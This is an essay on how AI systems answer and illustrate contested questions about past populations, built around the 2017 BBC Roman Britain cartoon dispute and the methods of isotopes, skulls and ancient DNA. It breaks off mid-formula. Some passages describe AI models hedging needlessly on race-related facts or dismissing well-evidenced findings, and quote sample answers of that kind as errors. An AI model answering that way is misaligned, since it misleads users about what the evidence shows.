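# How AI systems should answer and illustrate questions about past populations when historians disagree

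## The dispute over who lived in the past, and the two mistakes an AI system can make

Scholars disagree about who lived in past societies, particularly about how many people in a given town or army came from far away and what they looked like. The evidence comes from inscriptions, bones and DNA, and historians, archaeologists and geneticists interpret it differently. For Roman Britain (the province that Rome ruled from the mid-first to the early fifth century AD) and medieval Europe, the disagreement has also become political, because many people take it as an argument about immigration today. AI systems now answer questions on the subject and generate pictures of it, and Google's Gemini image generator caused public anger with such pictures in 2024. People were already making most of the arguments by the summer of 2017, when a cartoon for British schoolchildren started a quarrel on Twitter.

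### The BBC cartoon

The cartoon is from *The Story of Britain*, a schools series that ERA (2015), which licenses broadcasts for education, lists as BBC Two output from that year. The BBC put it on YouTube in December 2016. In it, a Roman commander supervises the building of Hadrian's Wall, the frontier across northern Britain, while his son loses the scarf from his father's uniform. The commander has dark skin. The BBC described the cartoon as showing life through the eyes of "a typical family".

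The dispute began on Wednesday 26 July 2017, according to *How diverse was Roman Britain?*, a post Nicholls (2017) wrote two days later. Paul Joseph Watson, an editor at the American far-right website Infowars, shared an image from the film. "Thank God the BBC is portraying Roman Britain as ethnically diverse," he wrote, and asked sarcastically who cared about historical accuracy. KQED's *A Cartoon's Black Star Prompts A Fight* reports that he also accused the film of pretending that Britain "always had mass immigration". Watson was making two complaints, one about the facts and one about the BBC's motive, and either could be right without the other.

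Mary Beard, then a professor of classics at Cambridge, replied in a tweet that the film was "indeed pretty accurate" and that there was "plenty of firm evidence for ethnic diversity in Roman Britain". That evidence concerns the province as a whole, so judging the film's one cartoon family accurate takes a further step, which she had no room to explain in a tweet.

On 2 August Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a statistician who wrote *The Black Swan*, joined in. He asked where the sub-Saharan genes had gone and asserted that North Africans were light-skinned. IAI's *Beard vs Taleb* quotes a tweet in which he called genes "better statisticians" than historians with their hearsay. Along with the insults, he made the argument that if many people of sub-Saharan African descent had lived in Roman Britain and had children there, some of their DNA should survive in the British population today. Genetic surveys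 of people with long-standing British roots find very little of it, so by this reasoning there cannot have been many such people.

In *How alt-right was Roman Britain?*, Cohen defended Beard by pointing out that the large People of the British Isles survey found no genetic trace of the Roman occupation, but also found none of the Danish invasions, which nobody doubts happened. Beard made the same argument using the Normans, according to IBTimes UK's *Mary Beard says she faced abuse from alt-right after challenging Alex Jones*. This weakens Taleb's inference, because a missing genetic trace is weak evidence of absence if well-documented arrivals also fail to leave one. But the comparison is imperfect. Danes were genetically close to people already living in England, so their DNA is hard to pick out, while African ancestry ought to be easier to see. The reply also provides no positive evidence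 that Africans were there.

On 7 August Cambridge's Faculty of Classics supported Beard in its *Faculty statement concerning ethnic diversity in Roman Britain*, which called the evidence that Roman Britain was a multi-ethnic society "overwhelming". Newspapers mostly repeated that word, but the same paragraph also says that the diversity was uneven, that it would have been far more noticeable in towns and military settings than in the countryside, and that "significant gaps in our understanding" remain. The faculty described genetic data only as promising and in need of careful interpretation, and did not comment on the cartoon.

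### "Typical"

The critics had a better argument than Watson's sarcasm or Taleb's genetics, and it concerned the word "typical". Calling a family typical is a claim about how common such families were. Much of the defence consisted of lists of known individuals, but even a long list cannot by itself show whether one household in ten resembled the commander's or one in ten thousand.

Sarah Zhang, a journalist at the *Atlantic*, read the entire Twitter thread and concluded that the two sides were arguing past each other. In a passage quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *Every kind of source must be interpreted*, she takes Beard to be saying that dark-skinned people lived in Roman Britain and Taleb to be saying that a mixed family was not typical of the time, and she calls these positions "not inconsistent". This is a charitable reading of Taleb, who said much more in his tweets, but it identifies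 the part of his argument that the historians' examples did not address.

The BBC could point out that no family is average in every respect, and that a family can be typical in its food, its gods and its quarrels over lost clothing without being typical in its complexion. But a child watching the film has no way of knowing which features to generalise from. Little is known about what audiences learn from such portrayals. Hingley (2021), in *Assessing How Representation of the Roman Past Impacts Public Perceptions*, notes a lack of detailed research into British attitudes to the Roman past, even though schools and the media do so much to form them.

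The film's defenders made different claims about it. The archaeologist Hella Eckardt, on a page from the University of Reading, calls the cartoon and the research behind it "entirely accurate". Beard called it "pretty accurate", and in a later public lecture, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Lecture Two*, she granted that the film was imperfect and said that a non-white official of high rank was "perfectly possible". In the same lecture she made a much firmer claim about the province, calling an all-white Roman Britain a myth. The ancient historian Neville Morley, as paraphrased in Book and Sword's *The Wellcome Trust and the Urban Graveyard Effect*, held that a dark-skinned official with a light-skinned wife would not have been unheard of at Bath or on the Wall. The introduction to the University of Warwick's *The Evidence for Diversity in Roman Britain* describes the family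 as the BBC's picture of a "typical" one, then defends the scene as "plausible".

"Entirely accurate", "perfectly possible" and "not unheard of" are very different claims, though the people who used these phrases may have had much the same inscriptions and burials in mind. Much of the dispute was about which of these claims the evidence supports.

### Quintus Lollius Urbicus

Quintus Lollius Urbicus, who governed Britain from AD 139 to 142, came up repeatedly. Beard suggested in the *Times Literary Supplement* that the BBC had loosely based the commander in its cartoon on him, "with a bit of a chronological shift". The shift is needed because Hadrian, who ordered the Wall, died in 138. Urbicus came from Tiddis, in what is now Algeria, where his tomb still stands, and his career also took him to Germany, Judea and Turkey. His link with the cartoon was Beard's conjecture, and Razib Khan, who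 writes on population genetics, remarks in his blog post *Roman cultural history has almost no demographic imprint* (2017) that nobody had asked the cartoonists what they intended.

Urbicus's career shows that a man from Africa could govern Britain, but not that any governor looked like the cartoon commander. A person's birthplace does not establish their ancestry, meaning the populations their forebears came from, and neither establishes their appearance. Roman Africa had Italian settlers as well as indigenous Berber communities, and Urbicus could have descended from either. His name does not settle the question, because Africans took Roman names. Beard wrote that he may well have been a Berber, "but it isn't certain". The University of Warwick page quotes that caution, yet a few lines earlier it introduces him simply as "a Berber from what is now Algeria". Writers often drop qualifications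 in this way, usually without meaning to.

Even if Urbicus was a Berber, we would still have to infer his skin colour. Khan reports that almost every modern North African genome he has seen includes some detectable sub-Saharan ancestry, but that many North Africans do not visibly show it. He says most of this ancestry arrived after the rise of Islam, when trade across the Sahara grew much larger, so modern Algerians are an uncertain guide to the Algerians of the second century. He thinks the chance that a Roman officer in Britain would have had visible black African ancestry is low but above zero, and somewhat higher, though still low, for an officer from Tiddis. These estimates count against using Urbicus as evidence for the drawing, but they don't show that a man from Tiddis must have been pale. In her Edinburgh lecture, Beard accepted that Urbicus's origin "doesn't tell us anything for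 sure about the color of his skin".

### Revision, hedging and the two mistakes

Rewriting history is an ordinary part of scholarship, but Watson accused the BBC of it as though it were misconduct. *Historiography* means both the writing of history and the body of competing accounts historians have given of a subject. A *revision* is a change in the accepted account, which is different from a denial of established facts. For example, archaeologists might re-examine a skeleton with a new technique and change their minds about where the person grew up.

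*Norm-driven revision* means changing a description or depiction of the past to serve a present value and not because of evidence. It can make the past look more or less diverse. A publisher does this by adding African faces to a Roman village so that all of today's pupils will feel included, or by removing the foreign garrisons from Hadrian's Wall so that the nation's ancestors will look pure.

Motives are often mixed. In *Roman Britain, Mary Beard, and the battle for control of the past* (2017), Greg Jenner, the historian on the children's programme *Horrible Histories*, told Prospect that the programme had turned towards global history because of recent trends in scholarship and because children now live in a globalised world. The second reason is a present-day concern, but the first may still be good history. In the same article, the Oxford historian Robert Gildea describes an opposing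 pressure to shore up national identities that global forces seem to threaten. He finds it in Britain and the United States as well as in Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Russia. A reader who finds a value behind an account has reason to check the evidence for it, but the value alone doesn't show whether the account is accurate.

A *hedge* is wording that lowers the stated certainty of a claim, such as "possibly" or "some scholars argue". *Calibration* is the match between the confidence an answer expresses and how well its claims are supported. Nearly everything a well-calibrated writer calls almost certain should hold up, and a fair share of what she calls possible should turn out false. The Cambridge statement, whatever one makes of its content, is a decent small example of the form calibrated writing takes, since it attaches "overwhelming" to one claim and "gaps" to the rest. *Mary Beard 'aggressively'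 trolled over ethnic diversity in Roman Britain* (Revesz, 2017) reports that Beard complained of her critics' "desire for certainty" on matters such as the ethnic make-up of the province, where certainty is not always available. Her complaint applies equally to admirers of the cartoon.

An AI system can be badly calibrated here in two ways. *Overclaiming* is stating a contested or weakly supported account of the past as settled fact. Suppose a pupil asks whether the family in the cartoon was normal for the time, and the system answers, "Yes. Historians have established that families headed by African officers were typical of Roman Britain." The historians in the 2017 dispute argued that such people were present, but the system cites historians for a claim about how common they were.

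*Dismissal* is treating a well-evidenced finding as doubtful or political because of whom it seems to favour. The same pupil might instead read, "The idea that people from across the empire lived in Roman Britain comes from modern identity politics, so treat it with caution." Here the system casts doubt on a claim that specialists make firmly, without giving any reason to do with Roman Britain.

An AI system can make either mistake in either direction. It overclaims if it says that everyone in Roman Britain was white. It is dismissive if it rejects the question about the word "typical" as an alt-right talking point, which is tempting because an Infowars editor did start the argument in 2017. Hedging everything isn't safe either. Saying only that "historians disagree" about Roman Britain makes the claims they agree on seem as uncertain as the ones they dispute.

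### How a language model comes to an answer

A language model is a program that continues text, and four things shape what it writes. The first is its *training text*. Developers have the model predict each next word or fragment of a word in a huge collection of web pages, books and articles, and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. What it then writes about Roman Britain depends heavily on what people have written and how often, with no separate check on who was right. The second is *training on human preferences*. People compare answers to the same question, or a second model trained on such comparisons scores them, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers that did well. Because raters respond to tone and caution as well as accuracy, this stage has a large influence on when the model hedges. The third is *system instructions*, standing text about manner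 and policy that the company offering the model usually places before the user's question and that the user normally does not see. The fourth is *search*. Many products fetch web pages when a question arrives and add passages from them to the text that the model continues.

Either mistake can enter at any of these points. Coverage of the cartoon shows how this happens with training text and search. *Faculty of Classics backs Mary Beard after Roman Britain diversity debate*, an article in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, prints a quotation from Beard in which Urbicus appears to be "the Ethiopian who met Septimius Severus on Hadrian's Wall". They were two different men. Severus, the emperor, died in 211, some seventy years after Urbicus governed Britain. The merged figure, a black African governor of Britain, would support one side of the argument, but he never existed. IBTimes UK wrongly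 attributed Watson's complaint to his employer, Alex Jones. A model that learned from these pages, or retrieved them in a search, could confidently repeat either error. More such material keeps appearing. Devereaux (2026), in *Fireside Friday, January 23, 2025 (On the Cowardice of the Statue PfPs)*, was responding to another quarrel on the same platform about diversity in the Roman Empire.

At the other two stages, the risk is that a model applies a general habit to the wrong case. If raters tend to prefer cautious answers on anything that touches race, a model may learn to hedge a plain statement about a Syrian's tombstone. A system instruction to stay neutral on political controversies may have the same effect if the model treats all of Roman Britain as one, and an instruction to be inclusive may push it towards the first of the two invented answers. These causes can be hard to tell apart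 because the user sees only the finished sentence, but they need different fixes. A badly worded instruction has to be reworded, while a model that confuses Urbicus with the Ethiopian needs better sources.

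## Working out what a question about past diversity is asking

Someone who asks an AI system "Was Roman Britain diverse?" could want to know whether any foreigners lived there, whether there were many of them, or whether a crowd in a Roman town looked like a crowd in London today. The evidence supports a firm yes to the first question and much less certain answers to the other two. A system that hasn't settled which question it is answering can therefore overclaim or dismiss a good finding, even if every fact it states is correct.

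### How many, and a share of what

Presence is the easiest thing to establish, because one good case is enough. Martiniano and colleagues (2016), in *Genomic signals of migration and continuity in Britain before the Anglo-Saxons*, sequenced nine ancient genomes from northern Britain. Seven came from a Roman-period cemetery in York, and one of those seven indicated Middle Eastern ancestry. So at least one person of Middle Eastern descent ended up in Roman York. Seven skeletons from one cemetery can't show that a seventh of the town had such ancestry, because frequency is a claim about the whole population. Typicality, which the BBC claimed for its cartoon family, is even harder to establish, since a group could make up a quarter of the population without its members being typical.

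A frequency also needs a unit. In April 2026, a team led by Marina Silva of the Francis Crick Institute posted *Genomic history and selection in Roman and early medieval Britain*, a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) based on 1,039 ancient genomes. The team found that only 20 per cent of its Roman-period individuals carried detectable ancestry from outside Britain. Metcalfe (2026), in *The Romans and Vikings left few genetic traces of their occupations*, reported instead that DNA from outside Britain made up about 20 per cent of the "genetic profile" of people from the period.

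The share of people with some foreign ancestry and the foreign share of a group's total ancestry are different measures. Take 100 people, of whom 20 have some foreign ancestry. If each of the 20 had one foreign grandparent and three British ones, foreign ancestry would make up 5 per cent of the group's total. It would reach 20 per cent only if all 20 were of wholly foreign descent. If instead everyone in the group were one-fifth foreign by descent, the total would be 20 per cent, but the share of people with foreign ancestry would be 100 per cent. Neither figure is the share of immigrants, because a person with foreign grandparents may never have left York. A model that retrieves the news story but not the abstract will probably repeat the wrong measure.

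Even a simple count of migrants can depend on the cut-off researchers use. In *Going south of the river*, Redfern, Gröcke and colleagues measured oxygen isotopes in tooth enamel from a cemetery at Lant Street in Southwark, the part of Roman London south of the Thames. These isotopes reflect the water a person drank as a child. Eight of the 19 people with results count as migrants under one published cut-off and five under a more cautious one, so "about two-fifths" and "about a quarter" are both honest summaries.

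### Where and when

James Gerrard, an archaeologist at Newcastle University, told Metcalfe that he doubted whether ancient DNA represents the whole population. Only about 200 of the preprint's genomes date from the Roman period, and they come more from cities than the countryside. According to a news report on thetimes.gr, the outside ancestry turned up mostly in towns and military sites such as Winchester, York and Gloucester. If both points are right, the 20 per cent figure is probably too high for the province as a whole.

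Suppose, to use invented figures, that one town-dweller in three had foreign ancestry, one country-dweller in fifty did, and nine people in ten lived in the country. About 5 per cent of the province's people would then have foreign ancestry. A town merchant who said that foreigners were everywhere and a farmer who said he had hardly met one would both be describing Roman Britain accurately. Districts of the same town could differ too. Redfern and colleagues cite a suggestion that early Southwark housed poorer people and non-citizens, while merchants and elites with ties to Gaul, Germany and Spain lived north of the river.

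Dates matter as much as places. According to the preprint, over 70 per cent of individuals in southern "Anglo-Saxon" Britain from the sixth century had incoming ancestry. A question about "ancient Britain" or "early England" could refer to the period before or after that change, and the right answer for one period would be badly wrong for the other.

### Birthplace, ancestry, appearance and identity

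Someone who asks "Where was she from?" may want to know where a woman grew up, who her ancestors were, what she looked like, or what she and her neighbours considered her to be, and the answers can differ. London Museum's *The surprising diversity of Roman London* recommends studying both childhood home and DNA because the two do not always match. Names are uncertain evidence too. A Roman tombstone from London commemorates a Tullia Numidia, whose name points to a region in modern Algeria and Tunisia, but she need not have come from there.

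A girl of about 14 buried in the Lant Street cemetery shows what happens when these questions are treated as one. Her third- or fourth-century grave was the richest there, and it held a folding knife with an ivory handle in the shape of a leopard. In Sapiens' *The Myth of Racial Purity in Roman Britain*, Rebecca Redfern, a curator at the Museum of London, writes that the excavators suggested the girl came from Carthage, in modern Tunisia, because of the leopard and the ivory. Redfern says later tests revealed that she grew up in the southern Mediterranean and had "white European ancestry and blue eyes".

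Told like this, the case is a tidy warning against guessing people's origins from their possessions. The research behind it is less tidy.

The evidence for a childhood abroad is good. The girl's oxygen value was one of the two highest then reported from Roman Britain, and Redfern and colleagues concluded that she grew up in a climate like that of the Mediterranean. They lacked the money to test strontium too, which might have narrowed down the place. *'Written in Bone'* (Redfern, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) later revised an earlier suggestion of North Africa to "southern Mediterranean". But Carthage is on the southern shore of the Mediterranean, so the revision doesn't rule out North Africa. The 2017 paper concludes only that her connections to Africa are "far from clear-cut". It also explains that the knife is weak evidence for those connections because leopards appear in art all over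 the Roman world, often with the god Bacchus or in arena scenes, and live in Asia as well as Africa.

Her European ancestry is more doubtful. The researchers labelled her "White European" based on the form of her skull, which they scored by eye. The Lant Street study used the same method, and its reference skulls came from three groups of nineteenth-century people: East and West Africans, Chinese and Japanese, and a European group of Germans, Dutch and white Americans. Redfern and colleagues acknowledge that the method was developed with too few people from North Africa and the southern Mediterranean, where this girl seems to have grown up. Researchers have to assign a Tunisian or Sicilian skull to the group it most resembles or leave it unclassified.

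DNA from her mother's line does not settle the matter. Her maternal type is HV6, which the 2017 paper places in southern and eastern Europe, west Asia and north-east Africa. The Sapiens essay mentions only the European part of that range. Eaton, Duggan and colleagues (2015), whose laboratory did the work, were more cautious than either in their *Museum of London Report on the DNA Analyses of Four Roman Individuals*. They said only that such lineages are most frequent today in western Eurasia, and noted that this kind of DNA traces a single female ancestor.

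The claim that she had blue eyes has the weakest support. In the 2017 paper, Redfern and colleagues say that the test identified her eye colour "with certainty". But the laboratory's first prediction gave blue a probability of 42 per cent, an intermediate colour 37 per cent and brown 21 per cent. By those figures, her eyes were more likely than not some colour other than blue. Very little usable DNA had survived, and when Eaton and colleagues applied stricter quality filters, they could not classify her eye colour and recorded it as "NA" in their summary table. Two members of the laboratory team also co-wrote the 2017 paper, so there may be an explanation for the discrepancy. The test did not cover skin colour.

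Her position in society is just as unclear. Her skeleton has signs that archaeologists associate with enslavement, but free people had them too. Her grave goods suggest some status. If she was free, she was almost certainly a Roman citizen, because the emperor Caracalla had granted citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire in 212. An accurate short answer is that she probably grew up somewhere around the Mediterranean, that her skull is tentative evidence of European ancestry, and that nobody knows what she looked like.

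The same 2017 paper describes a man from Mansell Street, on the other side of the Thames, whose results are nearly the reverse of the girl's. The researchers assigned him "Black" ancestry based on his skull, and his teeth indicate that he grew up in the London region. A count of migrants would include the girl but not him, while a count of people with African ancestry would probably include him but not her. Both would count towards "diversity", which is one reason the word causes confusion.

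### "Black", "white" and "ethnic"

These labels are modern. Redfern and colleagues acknowledge that their ancestry groups reflect present-day divisions, not Roman ideas of ethnicity, which were social and had little to do with skull shape. When someone today calls a person black, the word usually refers to skin colour, descent from sub-Saharan Africa, and a social position with a history in Atlantic slavery and colonial rule. Only the first two can apply to a Roman. "White" likewise marks membership of a group that people in Roman London had no concept of.

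The classicist Rebecca Futo Kennedy handles the problem by defining her terms. In a 2019 blog post, *Is there a ‘race’ or ‘ethnicity’ in Greco-Roman Antiquity?*, she asked whether either idea belongs in the ancient world. *Talking about Race and Ethnicity in Greco-Roman Antiquity* (Kennedy, 2021) defines ethnicity as a group identity based on a belief in shared customs, geography or descent. It defines race as a way of managing a population that builds prejudice and inequality into its institutions, using imaginary markers of difference that change from one society to another. Skin colour is one possible marker, and Kennedy calls race based on such physical traits or on descent "biorace".

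Like most of her colleagues, she used to think that ancient historians should write about ethnicity and leave race to the modern period. She now thinks this was a mistake, because she had assumed that race was a biological category, though an imaginary one, and so could only be modern. Under her current definition, asking whether Rome had races means asking how its institutions sorted people. Historians can't learn that from bones or DNA. Nor can they learn a person's ethnicity in her sense that way, because it depends on what people believed. Inscriptions sometimes do provide evidence of this, such as one that identifies a merchant in London as a man from Antioch.

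Kennedy warns that using these words in their everyday sense "can be worse than not using them at all". That is sound advice for a scholar who has a chapter to explain her terms, but poor guidance for answering a pupil who asks whether there were black people in Roman Britain. The pupil almost certainly wants to know whether anyone lived there whom we would call black today. Replying that the Romans had no such category leaves that factual question unanswered and implies that it was foolish to ask. Such refusals also tend to be selective, and a system that rejects "black" but accepts "the Romans were white" has taken a side.

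A better way is to keep the user's word and say in a clause how the answer is using it, for example "people we would call black today". Redfern does much the same when she writes about "black African ancestry" for a general audience. A longer explanation of how Roman categories differed from ours can wait until the user asks how the Romans saw such people, because it would then answer the question.

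### Answering, answering twice, or asking

A system should use the wording and the earlier conversation to work out which place and date the user means, which attribute (birthplace, ancestry, appearance or identity), and whether the user is asking if people with that attribute were present, how common they were, or whether they were typical. Some ambiguity usually remains. If one reading is much more likely than the rest, or if all the readings have the same answer, the system should answer that reading and say which one it is. If two readings are about equally likely and their answers differ, it should give both answers if they fit in a few sentences. It should ask for clarification only when the answer depends on something the user knows and the system cannot guess, and even then it can usually say something useful first.

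The question "Were there black people in Roman London?" has one likely reading, which is whether anyone we would call black today lived there. A reasonable reply is, "Very probably, if you mean people we would call black today. Researchers have identified several skeletons from the city as having African ancestry, though they relied on skull shape, which is a rough method. Nobody knows how many such people lived there."

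"Was Roman Britain diverse?" needs two answers, because people use it to ask both whether people from elsewhere lived there and how common they were. The system could write: "People from many parts of the empire lived in Roman Britain, especially in towns and around forts. They were probably a minority overall. In a large genetic study that is not yet peer-reviewed, about one in five of the Roman-period people sampled had detectable ancestry from outside Britain, though towns are overrepresented in the sample."

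Suppose a teacher writes, "I'm putting on a class play set in Roman Britain. How many of the characters should be foreign?" The answer depends mostly on the setting, which the teacher hasn't specified. A play set in a fort on Hadrian's Wall needs a very different cast from one set on a farm in the Midlands. The system should say that foreigners were much more common in forts and large towns than on farms, and then ask where and when the play takes place.

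## Weighing inscriptions, isotopes, skulls and ancient DNA

The claim that foreigners were more common in forts and large towns than on farms depends on several kinds of evidence that show different things. An inscription records what somebody chose to have carved about a person. Isotopes in teeth reflect where a person lived as a child. Skull shape and DNA both give evidence of ancestry, but DNA is far more reliable. If an AI system repeats a finding without mentioning the method, the reader can't tell what the researchers measured or how they are most likely to be wrong.

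### Inscriptions and texts

A specialist reads the stone, expands the abbreviated Latin and looks for signs of origin. The clearest signs are set phrases. *Natus* ("born") and *domo* introduce a birthplace or home, while *civis* ("citizen") and *natione* usually name a people. One inscription from Roman Britain gives somebody's home as Africa. That is very good evidence that a person from Africa was in the province, but, as with Urbicus, it doesn't establish ancestry or appearance.

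More than 3,500 inscriptions survive from Roman Britain, and about 2,400 have translations. Poniros (2021), in *The Biological Anthropology of Diversity*, searched the inscriptions and found 511 that indicate an origin. These include indigenous Britons, and some refer to whole military units, so 511 isn't a count of foreigners. Only 105 of the 511 have definite dates, which makes the group a poor guide to change over four centuries.

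For many of the 511, the evidence is weaker than a stated home. The First Cohort of Dacians, which appears in 27 inscriptions, was first raised in Dacia, roughly modern Romania, but nobody knows how many of its men were still Dacians when the inscriptions were made. Sextus Valerius Genialis served in a regiment of Thracian cavalry, but his epitaph identifies him as a member of a Germanic tribe. The commander of the First Cohort of Thracians came from Parma.

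Personal names are no more reliable as evidence of origin. Poniros classed two women from Cirencester as African because both were named Casta, which earlier scholars had identified as a typically African name, but acknowledged that origins inferred from names are ambiguous.

Inscriptions also overrepresent soldiers and officials, because the army put up a great many, and underrepresent the poor, who could rarely afford carved stones. Martiniano and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to know how representative the people named in inscriptions were. Written histories have a similar slant. Tacitus's *Agricola*, one of the main literary sources for the conquest, is a biography of the author's father-in-law, who governed the province.

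A count of inscribed stones overstates the share of well-travelled officers but misses many of the women and children who came with the army. It also misses migrants' descendants. Poniros cites a study of the city of Rome in which most inscriptions recording foreign origins seemed to come from first-generation immigrants.

### Grave goods

Archaeologists compare the objects in a grave, and their arrangement, with burial customs elsewhere. An imported object shows that the place had some contact with the region where it was made. The dead person may not have come from there, since traders could have carried the object and mourners chose what to put in the grave. The ivory leopard in the Southwark girl's grave misled her excavators in this way. Unusual grave goods are therefore best treated as a reason to test the bones. Archaeologists can also mistake a migrant for a local if her family buried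 her in the local fashion, and this error is harder to notice because nothing in the grave looks foreign.

### Strontium and oxygen isotopes

Isotopes are forms of the same element that differ in mass. Strontium passes from rock into soil, then into plants and the people who eat them, and the ratio of two of its isotopes varies with the local geology. The oxygen in teeth comes mainly from drinking water, and its isotope ratio varies with temperature, rainfall and distance from the coast. Tooth enamel forms in childhood and does not renew itself, so it preserves both ratios from that time. A laboratory measures them in a small sample of enamel and compares the results with the range expected for someone who grew up near the burial place.

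A value outside the local range suggests that a person grew up elsewhere, but it rarely shows where. The York man with Middle Eastern ancestry had an unusually low strontium ratio and an extreme oxygen value. Martiniano and colleagues thought he most likely grew up in an arid region on igneous or limestone rock. That description fits the Middle East, consistent with his DNA, but it also fits other places.

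Isotope analysis often misses migrants. Martiniano and colleagues note that British isotope values overlap considerably with those of much of western Europe and the Mediterranean coast, so a woman from northern Gaul could easily be classed as local. Her children would also be classed as local if they grew up in York, whatever their ancestry. Similarly, Hilts and Preedy (2025) report in *Branching out* that several Viking Age people on the Swedish island of Öland had central European ancestry but had grown up locally.

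Isotopes can also make locals look foreign. Lightfoot and O'Connell (2016), in *On the Use of Biomineral Oxygen Isotope Data to Identify Human Migrants*, surveyed published oxygen results from around the world and found large variation within single populations. They suggest this may come from differences in physiology and water sources, and from brewing, boiling and stewing. Boiling drives off the lighter oxygen faster, so a child raised on stew and weak beer can look as if she came from a warmer country. A narrow "local" range will misclassify some of these children as migrants, which is why the choice of cut-off mattered so much at Lant Street.

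### The shape of the skull

Skeletal ancestry estimation means inferring a person's ancestry from the shape or measurements of the skull. In the visual method, which researchers used on the Southwark girl, an anthropologist scores features such as the form of the nasal opening. In the metric method, she measures distances between fixed points on the skull and enters them in a program such as FORDISC. The program finds the combination of measurements that best separates the groups in its database, then calculates which group the unknown skull is closest to.

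FORDISC reports two probabilities that are easy to confuse. *Diversity aboard a Tudor warship* (2021) used both to compare the skulls of sailors from Henry VIII's ship the *Mary Rose* with three groups of recent men, labelled Black, Hispanic and White. The *posterior probability* assumes that the skull belongs to one of the reference groups and divides 100 per cent among them. The *typicality probability* measures how ordinary the skull would be within a group. A skull could therefore have a 95 per cent posterior probability of being "White" and still be unlike nearly every white person in the database, because the other groups fitted even worse.

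*Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology* (Mbonani, L'Abbé and colleagues, 2025) lists the groups in FORDISC's main reference set of skulls. About two-thirds of the skulls are from white Americans or African Americans, and the rest are from Hispanic Americans, Native Americans, Japanese, Chinese, Guatemalans and Vietnamese. The set has no North African or Syrian group, so the program cannot classify a skull as either.

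American forensic anthropologists have written this limitation into their rules. The AAFS Standards Board, set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, warned in a 2022 draft of its standard for such work that every method assumes the person came from one of the reference populations. The published *Standard for Population Affinity Estimation in Forensic Anthropology* (2023) excludes skeletons that are not fully grown, and the Southwark girl was about 14.

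The accuracy of classifying skulls depends heavily on which groups researchers are trying to tell apart. Mbonani and colleagues report that CRANID, a program with a worldwide database of over 3,000 skulls, was right in 39 to 48 per cent of cases. Another program, AncesTrees, was right in 93 per cent, but *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* (2025) reports that its accuracy fell to between 48 and 70 per cent in a highly mixed group. *Computed tomography as a solution to skeletal collection limitations* (2026) reports that sorting 312 South Africans into four groups by skull measurements was 62 per cent accurate, compared with about 25 per cent expected from guessing. The rate was 82 per cent for Black South Africans and 42 per cent for Coloured South Africans, a community largely of mixed descent.

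DNA provides an independent check on ancestry estimates made from skeletons. *Comparing Genetic and Physical Anthropological Analyses for the Biological Profile* (2023), a study in Milan, found that the two methods disagreed in 5 of 24 cases. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the DNA estimates, because the laboratory used routine identification markers that are not well suited to ancestry. *Dense SNP-based analyses complement forensic anthropology biogeographical ancestry assessments* compared the two methods on 611 unidentified bodies in the United States and also found mismatches, particularly in people of mixed ancestry. Othram, which publicises that study, sells DNA testing.

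Skull shape clearly contains some information about ancestry, but not enough to establish the ancestry of a single Roman skeleton. For example, DNA evidence overturned an earlier claim that the Beachy Head Woman from Sussex had African ancestry. Poniros used skulls more modestly, grouping those from each cemetery by similarity and looking for outliers. This can show how varied the skulls are without assigning anyone to a modern American category, but it can't identify where an outlier's ancestors lived.

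### The dispute over skull-based estimation

Forensic anthropologists, who examine unidentified remains for police and coroners, disagree about whether to estimate ancestry from skeletons. Bethard and DiGangi (2020), in *Letter to the Editor—Moving Beyond a Lost Cause*, called on their American colleagues to stop. They argued that the practice encourages the public to think of race as biological, and that it might hinder identification because investigators may put less effort into a case once they believe the dead person was Black.

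DiGangi and Bethard (2021), in *Uncloaking a Lost Cause*, added scientific objections, mostly to the visual method. Only five of the 17 visual traits in the standard toolkit correspond to measurements whose heritability anyone has studied. The scoring system descends from a list compiled at Harvard when physical anthropologists sorted skulls to try to prove the superiority of white men. A difference of one point on certain traits can change the result from "black" to "white".

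They were less critical of skull measurements and teeth, which they accepted have some demonstrated association with population groups. They objected to forcing an individual into a racial category, not to using this evidence in research on human history. Their criticism of visual traits applies fully to a Roman skeleton, although their worry about police effort does not.

Stull, Bartelink and colleagues (2021) replied to the original letter in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. They agreed that race is a social construction and that anthropology has a racist history. But they maintained, in a passage quoted in *On the persistence of race*, that skeletal features can still predict a person's likely social race, because these features correlate with the make-up of local populations. They cited research in which forensic anthropologists estimated ancestry correctly 90.9 per cent of the time.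 Cunha and Ubelaker give a practical argument in *Evaluation of ancestry from human skeletal remains* (2019): missing-person reports often describe people in racial terms, so anthropologists have to use those terms to help find a match. Mbonani and colleagues also call the estimate essential.

DiGangi and Bethard answered that success rates of this kind are circular. Researchers can check an estimate only if the skeleton has been identified, so they count only identified skeletons. A wrong estimate can send investigators to the wrong list of missing people, and the skeleton may then stay unidentified and never be counted. This is a good objection, but it doesn't measure how far the 90.9 per cent is inflated.

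The profession has so far kept the practice but reformed it. The board's 2022 draft replaced "ancestry" with "population affinity" (similarity to a reference group), required a stated degree of certainty, and recommended phrases such as "consistent with". The *Mary Rose* team gave archaeologists a different argument for continuing, which was that evidence of human variety in old remains becomes even harder to see if nobody looks for it. That is a reason to look, but a historian estimating how common a group was also has to consider how the method's errors affect the estimate.

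### Why rare groups are easy to overcount

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, archaeologists excavate 1,000 skeletons, of which 20 (2 per cent) have African ancestry. Their method detects 80 per cent of those 20 and wrongly identifies 10 per cent of the other 980 as having African ancestry.

| | African ancestry | No African ancestry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as African | 16 | 98 | 114 |
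| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged skeletons, or 14 per cent, have African ancestry. If the team counted every flagged skeleton, it would put the African share at 11.4 per cent, nearly six times the true figure. A method that is not especially bad can be this far off because it wrongly flags 10 per cent of a very large group and correctly flags 80 per cent of a very small one. Even if nobody in the cemetery had African ancestry, the method would flag about 100 people.

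Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 skeletons had African ancestry. The same method would flag 400 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so 89 per cent of its flags would be right, and it would slightly undercount the group. So a success rate from American casework, where Black and white people are both common, doesn't carry over to Roman York. The same problem affects studies that have estimated African ancestry from skulls in medieval London.

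Researchers can correct the count if they know the method's error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

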